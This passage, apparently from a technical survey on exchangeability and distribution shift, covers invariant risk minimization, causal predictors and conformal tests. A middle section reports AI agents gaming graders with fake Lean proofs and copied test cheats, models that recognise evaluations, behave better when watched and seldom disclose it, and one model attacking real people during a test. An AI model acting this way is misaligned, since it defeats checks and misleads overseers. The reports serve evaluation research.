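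*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to these two clues, which makes it easier to see how the penalty works. The answers are coded as +1 and −1, and error is half the average squared difference between prediction and answer. The best predictor that uses only colour predicts +0.7 or −0.7, a compromise between the two training settings. Multiplying its predictions by 1.14 would minimise the error in the first setting, and multiplying them by 0.86 would do so in the second. The slopes of the error at a multiplier of 1 are −0.07 and 0.07, and their squares add up to 0.0098. The best predictor that uses only shape predicts +0.5 or −0.5, and its best multiplier is 1 in both settings, so its penalty is zero. Its total error is 0.75, compared with 0.51 for colour, so its combined error and penalty is lower only if λ is above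 about 24.

The table compares the accuracy of each clue with the results for the trained networks.

| Predictor | Accuracy in training settings | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% and 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 90% and 80% | 10% |
| Network with ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network with the penalty | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Network with ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

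The penalty removed most of the network's dependence on colour without anyone identifying colour as the problem, but the images had to be sorted into settings where the strength of the colour link differed. Shuffling all the training images together, as is common in machine learning, would have lost this information.

### Where the penalty fails

Within two years, other researchers had proved that training with the penalty can fail to find the stable predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed the numbers in the two-clue example so that shape is right 90 per cent of the time. Colour is right 80 per cent of the time in one training setting, 75 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent after training. The table gives the errors, measured as before.

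| Predictor | First training setting | Second training setting | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor using shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Practical version of the penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors follow shape when the clues disagree, so they give the same yes/no answers. But the last one is much too confident when the clues agree, with a prediction of magnitude 0.96, and too cautious when they disagree, with a magnitude of 0.29. Its penalty is still zero because its best multiplier is exactly 1 in both training settings. The same is true in every other setting of this kind, including the reversed one, so even infinitely many training settings wouldn't raise the penalty. The full version of invariant risk minimization, which allows any final rule instead of only a multiplier, would reject this predictor.

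A shortage of settings causes a different failure. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data with some stable features and some whose link to the answer varies between settings. In the linear case, with unlimited data from each setting, the method finds the best stable predictor if there are more training settings than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise its solution relies on unstable features. With 100 unstable dimensions, the method would need at least 101 settings, and most datasets have far fewer.

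Non-linear networks can fail even more badly. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best stable one on the training data and incurs almost no penalty. On data far enough from the training settings, it makes nearly the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model. If the unstable links reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The penalty can't prevent this because it measures the predictor's behaviour only where there are training data.

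Arjovsky and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no guarantee for the non-linear case, and that their linear theorem requires more settings as the model grows. They hoped that two settings would often be enough, as in their experiments. The proofs don't rule this out for particular problems, but an agent would need some other reason to think that two settings are enough for its own problem.

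### Ordinary training on the benchmarks

Domain generalization is the task of learning from some settings and predicting in new ones without any data from them. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimization, later compared methods for this task on DomainBed, a shared set of image problems. According to Kamath and colleagues, the pair found in 2021 that ordinary training did as well as the best specialized methods when it used current networks and artificially varied images. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) also reports that most of the specialized methods it lists were about level with ordinary training on another benchmark, WILDS, though its own method did better than ordinary training on almost all the datasets.

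One explanation, already in the 2019 paper, is that the correct answer on many image tasks is whatever label a person gives after looking at the picture. People label pictures in much the same way everywhere, so the relationship between picture and label is already stable and a penalty adds little.

Tables of data about people don't have this advantage. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several settings. For each task, they selected the recorded features that causally influence the outcome, then trained some models on those features and others on all available features.

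Nastl and Hardt found that models trained on all the features were more accurate than models trained only on the causal ones in every task, both in the original settings and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to a new setting. Recent causal learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Algorithms that search for causes either failed to run or chose variables that predicted no better than the researchers' choices. The findings also held when the researchers allowed for having misclassified some variables.

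### Why causes may predict badly

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these tests didn't meet the conditions under which causes should help. They re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, were among those whose relationship to the outcome changed most between settings. Many of the other features had a stable relationship to the outcome, so models that used them gained accuracy at little risk.

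The theory guarantees stability only for the complete set of direct causes. If some causes are missing from the data and vary between settings, the outcome's relationship to the recorded causes can vary too. Machlanski and colleagues also point out that effects can be useful predictors, as symptoms are of an illness, and that a badly measured cause may predict worse than a well-measured effect.

The shifts may also have been too weak. Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome

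$$y=ax+s\,b\,r+\text{noise},$$

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features did better. When it changed to −1, the model with only x did better. If there is just one feature r, a and b are 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with a variance of 1, the average squared errors are as follows.

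| Features used | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only x | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| x and r | 1 | 1.25 | 5 |

The link between r and y must lose more than half its strength before ignoring r would have been better. The simulation shows that a predictor whose link with y reverses is harmful, but it doesn't really compare causes with non-causes, since r helps to produce y in the equation.

These replies explain the result, but it still holds as practical advice. An agent that has to predict outcomes in the next hospital or state usually can't tell whether its list of causes is complete, and Nastl and Hardt's tasks suggest that leaving out the other features will reduce its accuracy. Checking which relationships were stable in the past is a better guide than sorting features into causes and effects. But all these tests measure prediction on cases that someone else produced. An agent that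 changes a predictor creates a large shift of its own. For example, the amount of string predicts fruit well only until the agent starts adding string.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) separates the effect of a causal graph from that of varied data. It compares world models, which predict how an environment will develop, trained with and without a causal graph. When the models could observe everything and had matched training data, the graph made no difference to their errors in unfamiliar conditions. The graph did help when the models could observe only part of the environment, and when the layout changed.

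### What a robust agent must have learned

The benchmarks test whether causal knowledge helps in a few new settings. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent does well in a very large number of new settings, its choices must encode an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's average reward falls below that of the best possible policy.

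An example adapted from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, shows the idea behind the proof. An agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a plant will live or die. With the heating off, the plant dies 70 per cent of the time, and with the heating on, 10 per cent. An observer who doesn't know these numbers can work them out from the agent's choices:

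1. The observer asks what the agent would predict with the heating off. The agent answers that the plant will die.
2. The observer asks about a mixture of two changes. With probability q the heating is off, and otherwise someone makes sure that the plant lives. The observer lowers q until the agent changes its answer.
3. An optimal agent changes its answer when death has a probability of one half. This happens when 0.7q = 0.5, so q is 5/7. The observer divides 0.5 by 5/7 and gets 0.7.
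4. The observer does the same with the heating on, this time mixing in certain death, and finds that the plant then dies 10 per cent of the time. The two figures differ, so heating affects survival.

The observer can then move on to whatever affects the heating, and keep working back through every variable that influences the reward. The AI Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes this as an induction from the reward back through its causes.

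If the agent isn't optimal, the observer recovers only an approximate model. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05 points, for example, it might change its answer anywhere from q = 0.68 to q = 0.75, so the observer could infer a chance of death between 0.67 and 0.74. For small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an agent with a good approximate causal model can find policies with low regret.

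### The range of shifts

The theorem depends on exactly which shifts the agent can handle:

- **Changes to the environment.** The agent must have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including hidden ones. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that uses only that variable's own value, such as fixing it, adding 2 to it or swapping yes and no. A mixture applies such changes at random, with given probabilities.
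- **Information about the shift.** The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. An agent that manages without this information has a harder task, so the theorem covers it too.
- **Reward.** The rule for the reward stays the same, and the observer knows it.
- **Effects of the decision.** The agent's decision doesn't change the environment variables that affect the reward. A forecast meets this condition, but feeding a plant doesn't.
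- **Need to adapt.** No single policy is best under every shift.

There are also rare exceptions where, by numerical coincidence, changing a variable never alters the expected reward. The theorem doesn't require the agent to handle new variables or data with selection bias.

No real agent has passed a test this broad, and a benchmark with a few new settings is much narrower. The theorem is therefore compatible with Nastl and Hardt's findings. A model can predict well in the next few settings by using any stable relationships, causal or not, but it can't have low regret under every local intervention without information about what causes what.

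The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. An agent generally can't tell from one greenhouse's records of fruit and string which affects the other. So no training method can guarantee low regret both when someone changes the fruit and when someone changes the string without further assumptions or data. Invariant causal prediction has the same limit, so it identifies no causes from a single setting.

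Richens and Everitt prove that a robust agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model, so an observer could extract the model by asking for the agent's policy under enough shifts. They say the agent "must have learned" a causal model, but the proof doesn't show that the agent stores the model in any recognizable form or consults it when choosing.

### Extensions to agents that act

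The condition that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of what agents do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result without this condition and apply that version to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of its environment. Their earlier paper covered only optimal agents. Its algorithm had to be given the variables that the decision directly affects, and it could not recover the probabilities for those variables.

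A related theorem concerns many goals rather than many shifts. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals in one fixed environment must have learned to predict how that environment responds to its actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025), another version of the paper, adds that an optimal agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. Because the theorem covers only one environment, an agent could know exactly how its own greenhouse responds and still be unprepared for a different one.

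Both theorems originally required low regret in the worst case. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals, and allows the agent to choose at random. The recovered model then predicts the effects of the agent's actions. In general, it doesn't show which parts of the environment affect each other at the same moment. Without further assumptions, it also can't be used to determine whether a plant that died would have lived on a different feed.

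Agents often have to infer which setting they are in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that see only their own history of observations and actions. Everything such an agent knows about its current environment must be in its memory, so the question is which differences between histories it must preserve.

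## How language models and AI agents misjudge which cases are alike

An agent only has to remember differences between histories if they matter to its task. If its trials are exchangeable and each ends in success or failure, it can keep the two totals and forget the order. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt, the text they receive before answering, without further training. But in this process, called in-context learning, reordering the examples can change what a model predicts.

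### Forecasts that drift

If a Bayesian agent judges its trials exchangeable, its forecasts have the martingale property, which means that, given the first n outcomes, every future trial has the same probabilities:

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\quad\text{for every } k\ge 1.$$

Suppose eight plants out of ten have thrived, and the agent uses Laplace's rule to give the eleventh a 0.75 chance of thriving. It then makes up an outcome for the eleventh plant before forecasting the twelfth. If the made-up plant thrives, the next forecast is 10/13, or 0.77, and if it dies, the forecast is 9/13, or 0.69. The average forecast is 0.75 × 0.77 + 0.25 × 0.69 = 0.75. A made-up outcome contains no new information, so on average it doesn't change the forecast.

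*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) calls a violation of this property an "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its predictions by querying itself. The mistake resembles self-delusion, but here the false evidence is a made-up outcome rather than the model's own choice.

The martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for exchangeability. Suppose an agent multiplies its last forecast by 0.9 after each plant, and adds 0.1 if the plant thrived. Its forecasts don't drift on average, but recent plants count more than early ones. If it starts at 0.5 and sees five plants thrive and then five fail, it gives the next plant a 0.42 chance of thriving. If the five failures come first, it gives a 0.58 chance.

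Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In the simplest test, they showed a model 50 yes/no outcomes with a fixed success rate, had it generate many continuations, and compared these with the output of a Bayesian model. When each continuation was 25 outcomes long, most of the language models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian model. GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more frequent when the models generated 100 outcomes. In one test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated within 50 generated values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

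A small chance of error at each step could explain why the longer runs were worse. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100.

Drift matters when someone uses a model to fill in missing trials, as Cai and colleagues do to measure an agent's uncertainty. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company uses a language model to generate the other 50 results, then uses those to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's forecasts drift, the decision can depend on the order in which the results are generated, even though the company has learned nothing new about the drug. The model's uncertainty may be wrong too. As real examples were added, the spread of the generated results shrank more slowly for Llama 2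 and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few examples.

### What sensitivity to order costs

These tests show that the models weren't exact Bayesian learners, but they don't measure how much worse the models' forecasts were. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) uses code length to measure the difference. If a forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of p, the code length is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits for 0.9.

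Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's forecasts over all the orders. Write KL(b‖q) for the extra bits that a forecaster using q should expect to pay if b is correct. The average extra cost of reading the examples in one arbitrary order is then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J.$$

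The first term on the right is the extra loss that remains after averaging the forecasts over orders. The second, J, is the average loss added by using a single order instead, and it is never negative. For example, suppose the right forecast is 0.75, and the model's forecast is 0.65 for half of the orders and 0.85 for the other half. The averaged forecast is exactly right, so the first term is zero. Using a single order adds an average of 0.04 bits to the 0.81 bits of loss that even a perfect forecaster would incur.

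In simple tasks with many examples, Chlon and colleagues found smaller losses than this. After 256 yes/no examples, the extra loss per forecast was 0.020 bits for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. Both figures are for forecasts adjusted slightly to keep any probability from reaching zero. When the smaller model continued a series of number pairs, the extra loss was higher, at 0.13 bits for the next digit after 100 pairs. With only a few examples, the models' forecasts, averaged over different orderings, were closer to a Bayesian's than to the raw frequencies, which are zero for anything that hasn't happened yet.

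The researchers also measured how much averaging over orders saves in more practical tasks. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Task | Saving from averaging over orders |
|---|---|
| Exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.003 bits per answer |
| Arithmetic problems with multiple-choice answers | 0.07 bits per answer |
| Questions with unordered pieces of evidence, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.15 bits per token |
| The same questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.014 bits per token |

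On the exam questions, averaging over 16 orders changed accuracy from 69.9 to 70.1 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The averaged forecast got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of these wrong in every order the researchers tried. Averaging somewhat improves a model's probabilities, but it rarely corrects an answer.

The sensitivity comes from how a model represents position. When Chlon and colleagues trained small models without any information about position, reordering the examples left their forecasts unchanged. But removing this information doesn't always help. In a task where the first example was the relevant one, restarting the position count at each example raised the model's average loss from 0.12 to 0.66. As with Schwarz's alternating coin, someone still has to judge whether order matters.

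A model that predicts the next outcome almost as well as a Bayesian can still be unreliable when it generates a long series. If its log loss stayed 0.02 bits per outcome above the Bayesian's, the difference would add up to 2 bits over 100 outcomes, and the model would typically give the actual series about a quarter of the probability that the Bayesian would.

### Reusing stored attempts

Some agents store their past attempts and look up the ones that resemble a new task, so they rely on a judgment of similarity, much as a Gaussian process does for doses. Suppose an agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time when it starts from scratch. When it adapts a stored solution, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the old task is like the new one in the ways that matter, but only 10 per cent of the time if the two merely look alike. Reuse then helps only if more than 62.5 per cent of the cases it retrieves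 are like the new task in the ways that matter.

The agent also needs to know whether the stored attempt was any good. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A shared library automatically stored each proof that the grader accepted. One agent discovered that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that the text stayed the same but stated something trivially true. The grader accepted these fake proofs because they looked like real ones in every respect that it checked. The agent saved the discovery in its own memory for future runs, and other agents found fraudulent proofs when they searched the library for good techniques. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

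*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports controlled experiments on how AI agents copy bad solutions. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as hard-coding the expected answer, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In another experiment, agents saw a file containing a cheat, presented as their own earlier attempt and labelled as accepted by the system. Of 84 agents, 72 copied it, and all 84 did when the file attributed the same cheat to a teammate.

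An attempt marked as a failure can still be unsafe to store, because it shows agents a method that passes a faulty test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

Vaid also tested whether cheating carried over to a second problem, for which agents saw no earlier solutions. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Replacing the full history with notes therefore removed most of the effect, though notes might also lose useful details.

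The agents correctly judged the two problems alike, since both had a faulty test. But they wrongly treated acceptance by an automatic check as permission, and many cited that acceptance as their reason. The experiments don't show how often agents benefit from reusing good attempts, or how often a sound solution fails on a task that only looks similar.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave in use. They assume that tests and real uses are exchangeable, or at least that the model behaves the same way in a given situation whether or not someone is testing it. Dawid's condition for learning from other people's headaches has the same form, with imposed and chosen treatments in place of tests and real uses. The developers' assumption may fail if the model can recognize tests.

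The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. One finding is that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs in one test. The figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

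Because of this finding, testers can't assume the model was unaware that it might be in a test. But it may have considered the possibility without believing it, and even a model that believes it is being tested may behave as it otherwise would. The figure also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use. If it had the same thought in 96 per cent of ordinary conversations, the thought wouldn't help it distinguish them.

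Other work by AISI suggests that models do have this ability. In one set of tests, every model could reliably distinguish the institute's test scenarios from deployment data when prompted to do so. Models considered the possibility that they were being tested substantially less often in AISI's more realistic simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates recognizing a test from behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own audit used tools that read a model's internal states, and a second model judged the results. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the judge found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

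Telling a model that it is being tested gives a more direct measure. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) similarly reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

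If a model behaved like Fable 5.2 on that task, and recognized every test but never mistook real use for a test, testers would measure a cheating rate of 7 per cent, while the rate in real use would be 34 per cent. More tests would only make the 7 per cent estimate more precise.

Good results in tests are weaker evidence than bad ones. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 60 per cent chance of behaving well everywhere, a 35 per cent chance of causing harm in a tenth of all cases, and a 5 per cent chance of behaving well only in tests. A hundred tests without harm practically rule out the second possibility. The first rises to 92 per cent and the third to 8 per cent, and further harmless tests won't change these figures, because the model would pass every test in both cases. A single harmful act in a test would rule out both the first and the third.

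Evaluators can't count on a model to disclose that it has identified an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important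 evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, since a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated can do the same outside a test.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the possible explanations are improved training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. Better test results alone can't distinguish between the two.

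### Agents that see one another's work

A test of a single agent can also mislead us about a group, because agents that share their work can influence one another. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Every agent worked on a programming problem for five rounds and saw the code six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, with no labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that submitted honest code.

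When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

The gap between 44 and 2 per cent might not come entirely from copying. If some problems are more tempting than others, agents working on them will cheat more often and have more cheating neighbours, even if nobody copies. Vaid's smaller experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter controlled what each agent saw. The table shows the effect of adding one accepted cheat to the shared record.

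| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

The first model's starting rate is much higher than the 7 per cent for agents working alone. A likely reason is a sentence telling agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. In a small team, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test also raised the cheating rate, from zero with an empty record to 14 per cent.

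Someone who had tested gpt-5.6-luna on its own might have expected about 7 per cent of the agents in a network to cheat, but 30 per cent did. Trials of a lone agent aren't exchangeable with trials in a network. Within a network, one agent's action also changes another's outcome, which violates input–output contractibility. A tester could include the neighbours' code in the description of each trial, but would then need trials with the kinds of neighbours that agents will have when deployed.

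Interference also means that a network provides less evidence than its size suggests. If the outcomes of any two agents in a network of 256 have a correlation of 0.1, the network provides only as much information about the average cheating rate as about ten independent agents would, because 256/(1 + 255 × 0.1) is about 9.7. A tester therefore needs data from many networks to learn how networks behave, even if each network contains many agents.

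Even then, the results may not carry over to other tasks or models. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

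## Testing a symmetry assumption and limiting the damage if it fails

A tester who wrongly expects agents in a network to behave like agents working alone may not discover the mistake until the network is running. An agent that records its trials in order can sometimes detect a false symmetry assumption sooner. If the trials are exchangeable, each new result is equally likely to take any rank among the results so far. If new results keep ranking near the bottom, something has probably changed.

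### Betting against the ranks

A conformal test martingale turns this idea into a test that runs as data arrive. A martingale is the capital of a gambler in a fair game. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use one to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. In the greenhouse, the test has four steps:

1. The agent gives each plant a score by a rule fixed in advance, such as the actual weight of fruit minus the predicted weight.
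2. It turns the rank of the newest score into a number between 0 and 1,
$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n: a_i<a_n\}+u_n\,\#\{i\le n: a_i=a_n\}}{n},$$
where a_i is the score of plant i and u_n is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
3. It starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each p before seeing it. A bet multiplies the money staked by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1 for a bet on low ranks, 1 for a bet on high ranks and 0 for no bet. The agent first splits its capital equally among the three, and before each new plant it redistributes 1 per cent of the capital equally.
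4. It raises an alarm if its capital reaches 100.

If the plants are exchangeable, the values of p are independent and uniform, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. With the alarm set at 100, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 per cent, however long the test runs.

Suppose the agent has 300 ordinary plants on record when it starts betting. The heating then fails, and every new plant does worse than all 300. Each new p is close to zero, so the money on low ranks grows by nearly half with each plant, and the total passes 100 after about 15 plants. But the new plants also join the record, and as they accumulate, poor results are no longer unusual and the bets stop making money.

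Vovk and colleagues tested the method on models that had learned to predict the quality of white wines. When the test data switched to red wines, the capital rose to about 10^70. In a systematic comparison with the alarm at 100, the speed of detection depended heavily on the choice of score. With one type of model, the median delay was 70 red wines when the score was the signed prediction error and 222 when it was the absolute error. The median delay was 29 when the score measured only how far each wine's chemistry was from that of the nearest wine in the training data. Because this score ignores quality, it can also raise an alarm when the model's predictions are still good.

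*Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (2025) proves that the best score is the ratio of a result's probability before the change to its probability after. An agent rarely knows that ratio, so it has to guess what kind of change to look for. The bets require a similar guess. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) points out in *Betting on Moments* that the standard bets detect shifts in the average rank and may miss other changes. If the plants become more variable but no worse on average, p may alternate between 0.05 and 0.95. A bet on low ranks then multiplies its stake by 1.45 and 0.55 in turn, losing 20 per cent every two plants. A curved bet, 1 + 0.5(6p² − 6p + 1), gains 36 per cent at either of those values and loses 25 per cent when p is 0.5.

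A long period without change can also delay detection, because the agent's capital tends to shrink during it and must be recovered before the alarm can sound. One remedy is to compare the current capital with its lowest past value. This causes occasional false alarms, but with a threshold of 100 the average wait for the first one is at least 100 trials.

### Which violations a test can detect

The ranks are useful even when the outcomes are just successes and failures. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, prove that a gambler who bets directly on such outcomes, one at a time, can never make money if the bets must be fair under every exchangeable distribution. Suppose a bet multiplies the stake by a after a success and by b after a failure. If the bet must not favour the gambler at any success rate θ, then θa + (1−θ)b can't exceed 1 for any θ, so neither a nor b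 can exceed 1. Conformal tests avoid this problem because the gambler sees only the ranks.

Ramdas and colleagues escape it by running a separate game against every possible success rate and counting only the capital in the worst one. The result is an e-process, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 whenever the agent chooses to stop, provided the trials are exchangeable. For a record with k successes in n trials, theirs is

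$$E_n=\frac{\text{average probability of the record over all Markov chains}}{\max_\theta\,\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}},$$

where the average gives more weight to some chains than others. Again, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. On Schwarz's alternating coin tosses, it passes 100 at the twelfth toss and is about 17,000 after twenty. On his irregular record, with the same number of heads, it ends at 0.13.

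This test will eventually detect Markov dependence with probability 1, apart from degenerate cases. It can also detect some changes it wasn't designed for. Ramdas and colleagues simulated 5,000 independent trials with a success rate of 0.1, followed by 5,000 with a rate of 0.4. In such a record, a success follows about 34 per cent of successes but only 22 per cent of failures, because the successes are concentrated in the second half. The evidence rose above 10^20. It would shrink towards zero if the second phase went on long enough, so an agent that checked too late could miss the change.

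Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, found a simpler game that also works for measurements such as weights. The gambler learns the next two results but not their order, and bets on which came first. Under exchangeability the odds are even. Suppose instead that each plant in a pot has an 80 per cent chance of having the same result as the one before. If the last plant thrived and the next two are one success and one failure, the success came first with probability 0.8. A gambler who knows this can bet so that the stake is multiplied by 1.6 if the success came first and by 0.4 if the failure did, and will make money in the long run. In practice, the gambler estimates the probabilities from earlier results.

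Saha and Ramdas wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet proved that conformal tests are certain to detect even one class of violations in the long run. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) gives such a proof for a conformal test that checks a finished record for a change in distribution.

No test detects every violation. If the first coin in a long series has a different bias from all the others, the series isn't exchangeable, but one toss can't reveal the difference. The same is true of a single odd trial at the end, which could be the plant the agent wants to predict.

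### Prediction intervals that lose coverage gradually

The agent can't rule out every violation, so it also needs to know how much harm one would do. Ordinary conformal prediction gives an interval that is reliable under exchangeability. Suppose a fixed model predicts the fruit weights of nine plants, and its largest error is 0.3 kg. If a tenth plant is exchangeable with these nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than 0.3 kg.

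Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show what remains of this guarantee when the plants aren't exchangeable. The agent gives each past trial a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the new trial a weight of 1. It divides each weight by the total to get the normalized weights w̃_i, and uses them to choose the interval. Then

$$P(\text{the interval contains the new result})\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{TV}\bigl(R(Z),R(Z^i)\bigr).$$

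Here 1 − α is the target coverage, Z is the whole series of trials including the new one, and Z^i is the same series with the new trial and trial i swapped. R turns a series into its list of prediction errors. The distance d_TV is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two versions. With nine past trials, each with a normalized weight of 0.1 and a distance of 0.05, the loss of coverage is at most 9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.045. A 90 per cent interval therefore has at least 85.5 per cent coverage.

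The bound involves swapping only two trials at a time, a much milder change than reordering all of them. If the success rate alternates between 0.51 and 0.49, a long enough record will show beyond doubt that the trials aren't exchangeable, but coverage falls by at most four percentage points. The agent therefore can't judge from a martingale's alarm how bad its predictions have become. A change also does no harm to coverage if it doesn't affect the prediction errors, such as a shift in the weather that the model correctly accounts for.

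If conditions drift, the agent can reduce the possible loss by giving older trials less weight. The table is for 1,000 independent past trials and a distribution that drifts by at most 0.0001 per trial.

| Weight of a trial k steps back | Largest possible loss of coverage | Total weight of past trials | 90 per cent interval |
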